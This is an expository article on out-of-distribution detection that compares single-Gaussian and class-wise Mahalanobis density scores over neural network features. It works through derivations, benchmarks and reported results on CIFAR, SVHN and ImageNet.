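# One Gaussian or one per class: density estimates over neural features for detecting inputs from unseen classes

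## What is being detected, and the ways to fit the Gaussians

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution of a model's training data. For an image classifier, the usual case is a picture from a class absent from training, such as a photograph of an apple given to a network trained on ten classes that include airplanes, birds and trucks. Most classifiers rely on the assumption that inputs in use will follow the same distribution as the training data, which *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-set assumption. The network therefore labels the apple as one of its ten classes. An OOD detector is a test that runs alongside the classifier and rejects such inputs. Rejection can mean asking a person to look, steering a machine into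 a safe state or making no prediction (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023, *In or Out?*).

The classifier's own output is a poor basis for rejection. A network with $K$ classes ends in a linear layer that computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P(y=c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(w_c^\top f(x)+b_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(w_k^\top f(x)+b_k)}$$

These probabilities add up to one for every input, so all of the apple's probability has to go to airplanes, birds and the rest. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change them, so they show which known class fits best relative to the others, not whether any of them fits. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. ReLU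 networks are built from units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number drives the probability of some class towards 100%. Pixel values have an upper limit, so the theorem does not apply directly to images.

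Softmax probabilities are still somewhat useful for detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the highest probability tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, and later papers use it as a baseline for their detectors.

### Distance in feature space

The density methods start one step earlier, at the vector $f(x)$ in the formula above, which holds the penultimate features that the network computes just before its last linear layer. Each image has 512 of these features in the ResNet that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) used in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and 1,024 in SwinV2-B, a larger network that Müller and Hein (2025) examined in *Mahalanobis++*. The methods describe where the training features lie and score each new input by how far outside that region it falls. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution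 Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such methods conflate being far away in feature space with being OOD. No choice of Gaussian removes this limit, because no distance can detect an unseen class whose features coincide with those of a known one.

A multivariate Gaussian is the bell curve extended to $D$ dimensions. It has a mean vector $\mu$, which is its centre, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a $D \times D$ table with each feature's variance on the diagonal and, off the diagonal, a number for how each pair of features varies together. Its density at a feature vector $z$ is

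$$p(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{(2\pi)^D\det\Sigma}}\;e^{-\frac12 d^2(z)},\qquad d^2(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

The quantity $d^2$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, named after P. C. Mahalanobis, who introduced the measure in 1936. Some papers use the square root instead, which does not change the ranking of inputs.

Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that their covariance is 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. The points $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ both lie 1.41 from the mean in ordinary distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are

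$$\frac{1+1-1.6}{0.36}\approx 1.1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1+1+1.6}{0.36}=10$$

and the density at $(1,-1)$ is about 85 times lower. Neither coordinate of that point is odd by itself, since each is one standard deviation from its mean. What the training data hardly ever contain is the combination of one high and one low.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, use an equivalent form, $d^2=\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $y_i$ is the deviation along the $i$-th principal component of the data and $\lambda_i$ is the variance in that direction. In the example, the variance is 1.8 along the line where the two features agree and 0.2 across it, so a deviation with squared length 2 gives $d^2 = 2/1.8$ along the line and $2/0.2$ across it. Deviations in directions where the training features barely vary therefore add a lot to the distance.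 These directions may contain the evidence that an input is from an unseen class, or they may be noise. *ReMaD* (2026) drops them on the grounds that many features go unused and the distance would magnify those features.

### How many means, how many covariances

Fitting Gaussians to the features of a $K$-class network requires choosing how many means and how many covariance matrices to fit. These choices are separate, though people often conflate them. Three combinations matter here. Below, $z_i$ is the feature vector of training image $i$, $N$ is the number of training images, and $N_c$ is the number in class $c$.

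With one mean and one covariance, the fit ignores the labels:

$$\mu=\frac1N\sum_i z_i,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{all}}=\frac1N\sum_i (z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$$

The single-Gaussian score is the squared distance to $\mu$ under this overall covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed it for classifier features and called it the marginal Mahalanobis distance.

With $K$ means and one covariance, each feature vector's deviation runs from the mean of its own class, and the fit pools the deviations:

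$$\mu_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma_{\text{within}}=\frac1N\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The class-wise score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma_{\text{within}}^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$. It comes from Lee and colleagues, who negate it and call the result a confidence. In most papers, "the Mahalanobis score" without further comment refers to this one.

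With $K$ means and $K$ covariances, every class keeps its own shape:

$$\Sigma_c=\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

The score is again the smallest of the $K$ distances, but each distance now uses its own class's covariance $\Sigma_c$. The medical-imaging paper *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks* (2023) defines its score this way. A Gaussian's density also depends on $\det\Sigma$, which is constant when all classes share one covariance but differs between classes when each has its own. Ranking inputs by density therefore means adding $\log\det\Sigma_c$ to each distance before taking the minimum, which can give a different ranking from distance alone.

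$\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ is the average of the class covariances $\Sigma_c$, weighted by class size. $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ equals $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$ plus the between-class covariance, which is the spread of the class means around the overall mean. Subtracting the single-Gaussian distance from the class-wise distance gives a relative score, which needs no further fit.

A one-dimensional example shows how far the scores can diverge. Suppose two equal-sized classes have means −3 and 3 and variances 0.25 and 1.75. The within-class variance is then 1, the between-class variance is 9, and the overall variance is 10.

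| New point | Single-Gaussian score | Class-wise score | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway between the classes) | 0 | 9 | 5.1 |
| −1.5 (1.5 from the tight class) | 0.2 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 4.5 (1.5 from the loose class) | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.3 |

The most abnormal point is different under each fit. With the single Gaussian, the centre, where an input would count as most normal, lies in the empty gap between the classes.

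"Shared covariance" nearly always refers to $\Sigma_{\text{within}}$, which all $K$ classes share while each keeps its own mean. *MahaVar* (2026) describes a single matrix for all classes that pools deviations "from their respective class means", and *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), which applies the method to brain recordings, has one covariance "tied across all classes" and a mean for each class. A reader who takes the phrase to mean the covariance of the whole training set will compute $\Sigma_{\text{all}}$ and get a different detector. The name "Mahalanobis distance" is also ambiguous, since *TrustMix* (2026) uses it with one mean and one covariance over all the training embeddings. The reliable way to tell which version is meant is to check which mean the formula subtracts.

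The fits also differ in how much data they need. A covariance matrix over 512 features has 131,328 distinct entries. The single-Gaussian and class-wise fits estimate one such matrix from the whole training set. Fitting a separate covariance for each of 100 classes requires estimating about 13 million entries. In CIFAR-100, a standard set with 50,000 training images in 100 classes, each matrix would be estimated from only 500 images. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, note that the sample covariance has no inverse once the dimensions outnumber the samples, and that it becomes unstable well before that. They use shrinkage, which mixes the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix. The EEG study adds a small constant, 0.00001, to the diagonal.

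### From a distance to a decision

A detector flags an input as OOD when its score reaches a threshold. If the Gaussian model were exact, theory would supply the threshold. The squared distance of a point drawn from a $D$-dimensional Gaussian follows the chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom, whose mean is $D$ and whose variance is $2D$. In two dimensions 95% of normal points fall below 5.99, so the earlier point with a score of 1.1 passes and the one with 10 fails. For 512 features the typical score is 512, give or take 32, and the 95% threshold is about 566. (For the class-wise score this law describes the distance to an input's own class mean. The nearest mean can only be closer.)

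Rippel and colleagues tried this on photographs of manufactured goods, where the task is to find defects. They fitted one Gaussian per product to features from a pretrained network, EfficientNet-B0, and set the threshold so that 0.3% of normal images should raise an alarm, but 99.8% did. Adding altered copies of the images to the training set reduced the rate to 13.5%, still 45 times the target. They attribute the excess to having too few images relative to the number of features. A small sample tends to understate the variance in the directions where the features vary least, and dividing by a variance that is too small inflates the distance of every new image. Any departure of the features from a Gaussian distribution would add to the error. Although the theoretical threshold failed, the scores were still useful, because defective images mostly scored higher than sound ones.

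Practitioners therefore read the threshold off data. They score in-distribution images that played no part in the fit and choose the value below which, say, 95% of them fall. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, give this procedure a guarantee. With $n$ held-out scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, where higher means more abnormal, a new input with score $s$ gets the p-value

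$$\hat u=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If 19 of 999 held-out images score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 0.02. Flagging every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less produces false alarms on at most 5% of normal inputs, however the features are distributed, provided the held-out and new inputs come independently from the same distribution. The 5% is an average over possible held-out sets, and an unlucky set can produce more false alarms, so Bates and colleagues also derive a stricter version that holds with high probability for the particular set used.

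None of this controls how often OOD inputs are missed. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), in-distribution data are enough to fix the false-alarm rate, but trading it off against the miss rate would take OOD examples, which are normally unavailable. A threshold on a badly chosen Gaussian can therefore give exactly the intended false-alarm rate and still fail to detect most unseen classes.

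### Metrics and test sets

Researchers compare detectors by measuring how well their scores separate images from classes the network never trained on from ordinary test images. The most common measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes it as the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input gets a more abnormal score than a random in-distribution one. A score that does no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect score has 100%. Computing the AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

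FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. Lower is better. Lee and colleagues report the complement, the share correctly rejected, so 90% in their tables is an FPR95 of 10%. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) treats OOD inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. The two versions of FPR95 are not comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

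Results also depend on how much the test images differ from the training data. Near-OOD inputs are unseen but resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs plainly differ from them. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first release of a benchmark that runs many detectors under common rules, defines near-OOD images as differing from the training data only in what they depict, and far-OOD images as also differing obviously in style.

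Most small-scale experiments use CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes of everyday objects and animals, or CIFAR-100, which has the same numbers of images in 100 classes. Each serves as near OOD for a network trained on the other. SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, is far OOD for both. Larger experiments train on ImageNet (specifically ImageNet-1K), which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Those classes cover so much that meaning alone no longer separates near from far OOD, so Zhang and colleagues sort the ImageNet test sets into near and far partly by how hard they are to detect.

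With so many classes it is also hard to find images that are truly OOD. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of the popular test sets and found that 59.5% of those from Places showed an object from an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly treats such an image as in-distribution loses points. Their replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image by eye. For example, they count the northern elephant seal as OOD because it has no external ears and so does not belong to ImageNet's class "sea lion".

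## The case for one mean per class with a shared covariance

Lee and colleagues introduced the class-wise score in 2018 as an addition to classifiers that are already trained. Competing detectors used the softmax output. Lee and colleagues justified modeling the features as Gaussian with a shared covariance by citing a result from classical statistics that Gaussian classes with one common covariance produce class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. This model is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), and *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) still calls the shared covariance "the LDA assumption".

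### How Gaussian classes produce a softmax

Suppose the features of class $c$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma$, with the same $\Sigma$ for every class, and let $q_c$ be the share of inputs that belong to class $c$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of class $c$ for a feature vector $z$:

$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{q_c\,p(z\mid c)}{\sum_k q_k\,p(z\mid k)}$$

The factor in front of each Gaussian density depends only on $D$ and $\det\Sigma$. It is the same for every class, so it cancels. What remains of each density is $e^{-\frac12 d_c^2(z)}$, where the squared distance to the class mean expands to

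$$d_c^2(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

The quadratic term $z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z$ does not involve the class. It therefore appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels too:

$$P(y=c\mid z)=\frac{\exp\left(\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\frac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log q_c\right)}{\sum_k\exp\left(\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-\frac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log q_k\right)}$$

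This is a softmax over linear functions of $z$, with weights and biases

$$w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\qquad b_c=-\tfrac12\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log q_c$$

If each class had its own covariance, the quadratic terms would not cancel, and the boundary between two classes would generally be curved. A network's last layer can only produce flat boundaries in feature space, which is why the derivation leads to a shared covariance.

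The cancelled term is also what separates the detector from the classifier. Rearranging the expansion gives

$$d_c^2(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\,(w_c^\top z+b_c)+2\log q_c$$

so the distance contains the logit plus the quadratic term that the softmax lost. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, illustrate the difference with two equal-sized classes in one dimension, with means −2 and 2 and variance 1. The probability of the right-hand class is then $1/(1+e^{-4z})$.

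| Point | Highest softmax probability | Class-wise score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (midway) | 50% | 4 |
| 2 (a class mean) | 99.97% | 0 |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 4 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 16 |

The point 6 lies four standard deviations from the nearer mean. Its softmax probability is nearly 100%, but its class-wise score is the most abnormal in the table.

### Why the implication runs one way

Lee and colleagues then reasoned in the other direction, suggesting that because a trained network ends in a softmax, its features "might also follow" Gaussian distributions with a shared covariance. The derivation does not support that step, because a softmax fixes only the ratios between the class probabilities at each point, not how many inputs fall there.

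In a counterexample with the same softmax, $1/(1+e^{-4z})$, $z$ is drawn uniformly from the interval between −10 and 10, and each point joins the right-hand class with the probability that the softmax gives. The softmax is exactly correct for these data, but each class is spread almost evenly over half of the interval, not in a bell curve. The softmax would also be correct for any other distribution of $z$.

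Logistic regression, a softmax on a linear layer, makes no assumption about how the inputs are distributed, whereas LDA assumes they come from a mixture of Gaussians, as Penn State's *Connection between LDA and logistic regression* explains. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) uses this freedom to compute a density from the logits. Adding a number to all the logits of one image changes that density but not the class probabilities, and the number can be different for every image, as *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes. The equivalence with the softmax therefore makes the Gaussian model a natural guess, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

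### Accuracy and Euclidean distance as evidence

In their first experiment, Lee and colleagues used the Gaussian fit as a classifier, assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. With a 34-layer ResNet, it was 94.13% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 77.86% on CIFAR-100, against 93.61% and 78.08% for the network's own softmax. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the Gaussian classifier was 3.6 points less accurate than softmax (74.01% against 77.64%). On ImageNet it was 5.4 points less accurate with an 18-layer ResNet and 2.2 points less accurate with a 101-layer one.

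These results show that the class means and shared covariance put the boundaries between known classes in roughly the right place, but they are weak evidence about density. In a simulation on the Penn State page, each of two classes is a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve, so LDA wrongly assumes a single bell curve per class. LDA still misclassified only 23.15% of the test points, against 22.05% for logistic regression. A wrong density model can therefore classify nearly as well as a softmax. A detector depends on the density far from the boundaries, which classification accuracy does not test.

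Lee and colleagues found that their Mahalanobis score separated CIFAR-10 from other images better than Euclidean distance, which treats all directions alike. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the OOD set, Kamoi and Kobayashi report an AUROC of 89.33% for Euclidean distance from the mean and 93.92% for the class-wise Mahalanobis score. The highest softmax probability reaches 89.88%, so Euclidean distance had no advantage over it. The gain came from scaling distance in each direction by the spread of the features in that direction. The labels may not have contributed, since Kamoi and Kobayashi's single Gaussian also reached 93.92%.

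### Input pre-processing and the combination of layers

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the Gaussian fit, and the results that made the method well known come from this larger system.

Input pre-processing changes the image slightly before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class mean $\hat c$, computes how the distance to it depends on each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that reduces the distance:

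$$\hat x=x-\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x\, d_{\hat c}^2(f(x))\right)$$

It then scores the changed image. The idea comes from ODIN, an earlier detector that nudges the image in a similar way to raise the softmax probability, and also divides the logits by a large constant, the temperature. The nudge helps because it tends to raise the confidence score of in-distribution images more than that of OOD images, as ODIN's developers observed and Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) recount in *Generalized ODIN*.

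The detector also uses features from earlier layers. At the end of each block of layers, it averages each channel over the image to get one number per channel. It fits class means and a shared covariance to these vectors and computes a class-wise score for each block. The final score is a weighted sum of the block scores. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last layer did.

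Their ablation shows what each technique contributed for the CIFAR-10 ResNet with SVHN as the OOD set:

| Detector | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.88 | 67.53 |
| ODIN | 96.65 | 13.45 |
| Class-wise score alone | 93.92 | 45.49 |
| With input pre-processing | 98.30 | 7.74 |
| With combined layers | 98.37 | 8.55 |
| With both | 99.14 | 3.58 |

The Gaussian fit alone did not beat ODIN, and its FPR95 was more than three times ODIN's. But ODIN includes pre-processing, so it is fairer to compare it with the class-wise score after pre-processing, which beat ODIN by 1.65 points of AUROC.

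### Which results needed OOD data

Unlike the class-wise score alone, both additions need tuning. In the ablation, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the OOD set being tested. They chose $\varepsilon$ from eleven values and trained the layer weights by logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. The detector that reached 99.14% on house numbers had therefore been tuned on other house-number images. ODIN was tuned with the same kind of data, so the comparison was fair, but a real deployment would rarely have such a sample.

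Lee and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the experiments with adversarial examples in place of OOD images. They made these with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts the pixels of an image like those in the training set to raise the classifier's error. Kamoi and Kobayashi instead tuned the detector on SVHN and tested it on two other OOD sets, TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and LSUN (photographs of ten kinds of scene). The table gives AUROC in per cent for the full method on ResNets.

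| Trained on | OOD test set | ODIN, tuned on the test set's source | Class-wise, tuned on the test set's source | Class-wise, tuned on FGSM | Class-wise, tuned on SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.7 | 99.1 | 95.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 94.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.1 | 99.7 | 99.5 | 86.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 93.9 | 98.4 | 84.4 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 87.6 | 98.2 | 87.9 | 58.4 |
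| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 85.6 | 98.2 | 82.3 | 43.4 |

Lee and colleagues say that their class-wise method tuned on FGSM outperforms even ODIN tuned on OOD images. Across the 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set in their paper, it does better in 13, ties in one and does worse in four, including the pair from the ablation. When ODIN is also tuned on FGSM, the class-wise method does better in all 18.

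Tuning on the wrong OOD set can do more damage than tuning on FGSM. The CIFAR-100 detector tuned on house numbers had an AUROC of 43.4% on LSUN scenes, which is worse than chance, so it tended to rate those scenes as more normal than CIFAR-100's own test images. When Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned the same detector on TinyImageNet or LSUN instead, its AUROC stayed above 90% on the OOD sets it wasn't tuned on. Someone with only one OOD set to tune on can't know in advance which outcome to expect.

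Later researchers therefore simplified the method. Hsu and colleagues weighted all layers equally and chose the $\varepsilon$ that most increased the score of held-out in-distribution images, so they needed no OOD data. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) left out the layer combination because it requires OOD examples, and *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021) used a single late block for the same reason. Most recent papers use only one feature vector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) and *MahaVar* both define the Mahalanobis score this way, without pre-processing or other layers. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) still runs a version that learns layer weights from FGSM images, though, alongside one that uses only the penultimate features. The 93.92% row of the ablation is the relevant one for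 the score as most papers now use it.

A score that uses only the penultimate features can still beat ODIN. Morteza and Li fit one mean per class and a shared covariance to these features, then sum the densities of all the classes instead of using only the nearest class. They tested detectors on a WideResNet, a ResNet variant with more channels per layer, and averaged the results over six OOD sets. Their score reached an AUROC of 93.23% for CIFAR-10 and 82.67% for CIFAR-100, against 91.09% and 77.43% for ODIN. However, ODIN had a slightly better FPR95 on CIFAR-10 (35.71% against 37.21%, where lower is better).

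### What speaks for the shared fit

If the Gaussian model is right, the class-wise score is close to the quantity a detector should use. The density of the training features is then a mixture of $K$ Gaussians, and low density is the best available sign of an OOD input when nothing is known about where OOD inputs fall. The nearest-class distance approximates that mixture. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the points 0 and 4 both score 4, although the density at 0 is twice as high because both classes contribute to it. These two points contradict a theorem in *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), which states that the nearest-class distance is an exactly optimal test under this model. The error is small, though. For classes of equal size, Morteza and Li show that the approximation shifts the log-density by at most $\log K$, or 4.6 for 100 classes, while half the squared distance of a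 typical input with 512 features is around 256, give or take 16. In their experiments, the nearest-class distance and the full mixture differed by at most 0.03 points of AUROC.

The fit also captures the clusters that a classifier creates, which a single Gaussian misses, and it still needs only one covariance matrix, estimated from all the training images. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto suggest sharing the matrix in this way when there are many dimensions. The method assumes that all classes have the same covariance, which Kamoi and Kobayashi call implausible, since real classes may differ in shape. However, Lee and colleagues found the method fairly tolerant of poor training data. When they trained ResNets on fewer CIFAR-10 images, or gave some images random labels, its detection performance held up better than that of ODIN or the softmax baseline.

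Another advantage is that the network needs no retraining. Fitting the Gaussians takes one pass over the training images and a matrix inversion. Müller and Hein point out that the best models are often pretrained on very large datasets, some of them not public, so changing the training is usually not feasible. A method that works on the finished network is then the only practical choice, provided some labelled in-distribution data are available for the fit.

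Finally, the model can take in a new class cheaply. Lee and colleagues compute the new class's mean and covariance from its images and update the shared matrix:

$$\Sigma\leftarrow\frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma+\frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes so far. An input type that the detector used to reject can thus become a known class without any change to the network. They tested this by training a ResNet on half of CIFAR-100's classes and adding the other 50 one at a time. Their measure was the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the original classes against accuracy on the new ones. The Mahalanobis classifier reached 40.0%, compared with 32.9% for Euclidean distance to the class means and 32.7% for a softmax whose last layer they retrained with a small store of old images. With all of CIFAR-100 as the starting point and 100 ImageNet classes to add, the figures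 were 22.1%, 17.1% and 15.6%. The low absolute values reflect a limit of the approach, which can separate new classes only along feature directions that the network learned for the old ones.

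## The case for one Gaussian fitted to all the training data

The class-wise score detects many OOD inputs even though its central assumption looks false. In 2020, Kamoi and Kobayashi proposed that the score works because it relies on feature directions that barely matter for telling the classes apart. To test this, they built a detector that ignores the labels.

The argument starts from a classifier of handwritten digits with only two features in its penultimate layer, so its feature vectors are easy to plot. The classes spread out from the origin like the spokes of a wheel. The last layer multiplies the feature vector by one weight vector per class, so the vector's direction largely decides the class, while its length can vary. Each class is therefore long along its spoke and narrow across it. A shared covariance gives every class the same shape and orientation, so it cannot fit them all.

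Sharing a covariance can discard a lot of information about the shape of each class. Suppose one class has a variance of 4 horizontally and 0.04 vertically, and a second class of equal size has the reverse. The shared covariance then has a variance of 2.02 in both directions, so its contours are circles. A point one unit above the mean of the first class is five standard deviations away under that class's own covariance, a squared distance of 25, but its squared distance under the shared covariance is about 0.5.

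The class-wise score should therefore work badly with two features. Real networks have hundreds of features, and Kamoi and Kobayashi suspected that the score works because of something that happens only in high dimensions.

### Directions that classification barely uses

In a large feature space, a few directions hold most of the variance of the training data. Kamoi and Kobayashi hypothesize that the classifier depends on these directions, where the spokes make the shared Gaussian a poor fit, while the detector uses all the others.

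Kamoi and Kobayashi tested the hypothesis on a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ranking the principal components of its 512 features by variance. Logistic regression on all 512 components classified 94.1% of images correctly, and the first nine alone did equally well. Components 10 to 512 reached only 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. They call their choice of nine arbitrary, but nine is the largest number of independent directions in which the means of ten classes can differ.

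The components that classification barely uses still react to unfamiliar images. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fed house numbers from SVHN to the network, the features varied more than those of CIFAR-10 images even along components with very little variance in training. To measure how much this helps detection, they defined the partial Mahalanobis distance, which keeps only some terms of the distance:

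$$\Delta_S^2(z)=\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $S$ is the set of components to keep, and $y_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are again the deviation and the variance along component $i$.

Dividing by $\lambda_i$ gives every direction the same weight. Each term averages 1 over the training data, provided deviations are measured from the mean that the fit assigns to each input. The first nine components hold about 70% of the variance but contribute only 9 of the 512 units in a typical distance. Small effects in the other 503 directions can therefore add up. If each of those terms is 10% larger than normal for an OOD input, its distance rises by about 50. Under the Gaussian model, the distances of normal inputs have a standard deviation of about 32, so such an input would often stand out even though no single direction looks unusual.

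The results for SVHN, with penultimate features only, were as follows:

| Score | Components used | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wise | all | 93.92 |
| Class-wise | 10 to 512 | 94.05 |
| Class-wise | 1 to 9 | 88.09 |
| Single-Gaussian | all | 93.92 |
| Single-Gaussian | 10 to 512 | 93.94 |
| Euclidean distance from the mean | – | 89.33 |

Removing nine of the 512 terms was unlikely to change the score much, so the match between the first two rows is weak evidence by itself. The low-variance components also detect house numbers better than the nine high-variance ones do, which is more informative. Those nine still reach 88.09% with less than 2% of the directions, so each probably carries more information than a typical low-variance one.

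The class-wise rows also use slightly different components from the classification test. Kamoi and Kobayashi subtracted the nearest class mean from each feature vector before computing the class-wise components, but did not subtract class means for the classification test. The single-Gaussian score uses the same components as that test, so its detection results can be compared directly with classification accuracy. Components 10 to 512 give 20.5% classification accuracy but score 93.94% at detecting house numbers.

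### What happens without the labels

The single-Gaussian score follows from the same reasoning. In a direction where all the class means coincide, one Gaussian for all the data has the same centre and variance as the class-wise fit. If detection relies mainly on such directions, replacing ten means with one should make detection only slightly worse, and against SVHN it was no worse. Kamoi and Kobayashi conclude that the usual motivation for the class-wise score is mistaken. Lee and colleagues derived that score from the softmax, but its success against SVHN doesn't depend on knowing the classes.

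The two additions from the original method help the single Gaussian just as much. Combining layers raises its AUROC on SVHN to 98.33%, and input pre-processing brings it to 99.10%, compared with 98.37% and 99.14% for the class-wise score. Kamoi and Kobayashi also found a different reason why pre-processing helps the class-wise score from the one ODIN's developers had described. The nudge moved the features of SVHN images more than those of CIFAR-10 images. As the nudge grew, the average distance of the SVHN images first fell and then rose well above its starting value, while the average for CIFAR-10 images was still below its starting value. On other pairs of datasets, the nudge neither had this effect nor improved detection.

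Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a theoretical reason to rely on low-variance directions. They consider unlabelled data, and object to treating low density as the sign of an OOD input because density partly reflects how common something is. In a training set of dogs, a rare breed such as the Norwegian Lundehund would probably lie in a region of low density, but it is still a dog. They look instead for what all the training images have in common.

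They define an invariant as a function $g$ of the features that is zero for every training image but not zero everywhere. Noisy data rarely have exact invariants, so they search for functions $g_k$ whose average square $e_k$ over the training images is as small as possible. Each function must have a gradient of length 1, which prevents it from becoming small merely by shrinking, and the gradients must be orthogonal to each other, so that each function captures something new. A new input with features $z$ gets the score

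$$s^2(z)=\sum_k\frac{g_k(z)^2}{e_k}$$

An input therefore scores high if it breaks a tight regularity, while breaking a loose one adds little to the score. If every $g_k$ must be a linear function plus a constant, the solution is principal component analysis in reverse order, so the first invariant is the direction of least variance. Then $e_k$ is the variance along the $k$-th direction, and the score equals the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean under the overall covariance.

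Probably the best argument for the single Gaussian is that it can detect inputs that break linear regularities in the training features. This doesn't require the features to be Gaussian. One bell curve describes the density badly when the classes form clusters with empty gaps between them, but the training features can still obey linear regularities. However, an unseen class that obeys the same regularities as the known ones will go undetected.

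### Results across networks and test sets

Kamoi and Kobayashi compared the two scores on a ResNet and a DenseNet, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as training sets and three OOD sets for each. They used pre-processing and combined layers. When they tuned the detectors on images from the OOD set being tested, the AUROCs of the two scores never differed by more than 0.8 points in the 18 comparisons. The single Gaussian was ahead in eight and behind in four. However, every AUROC was above 97%, which leaves little room for a difference.

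They also tuned the detectors on one OOD set, or on FGSM adversarial images, and tested them on another. The two scores were again close in most of these 54 comparisons, but in seven they differed by more than five points. The class-wise score was better in four of the seven and the single Gaussian in three. The table shows six of the seven, with AUROC in per cent.

| Network and training set | Tuned on | Tested on | Class-wise | Single-Gaussian |
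|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | LSUN | 43.4 | 76.7 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | TinyImageNet | 58.4 | 85.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | FGSM | SVHN | 67.5 | 88.4 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | LSUN | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | SVHN | 97.9 | 78.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | FGSM | SVHN | 93.2 | 78.4 |

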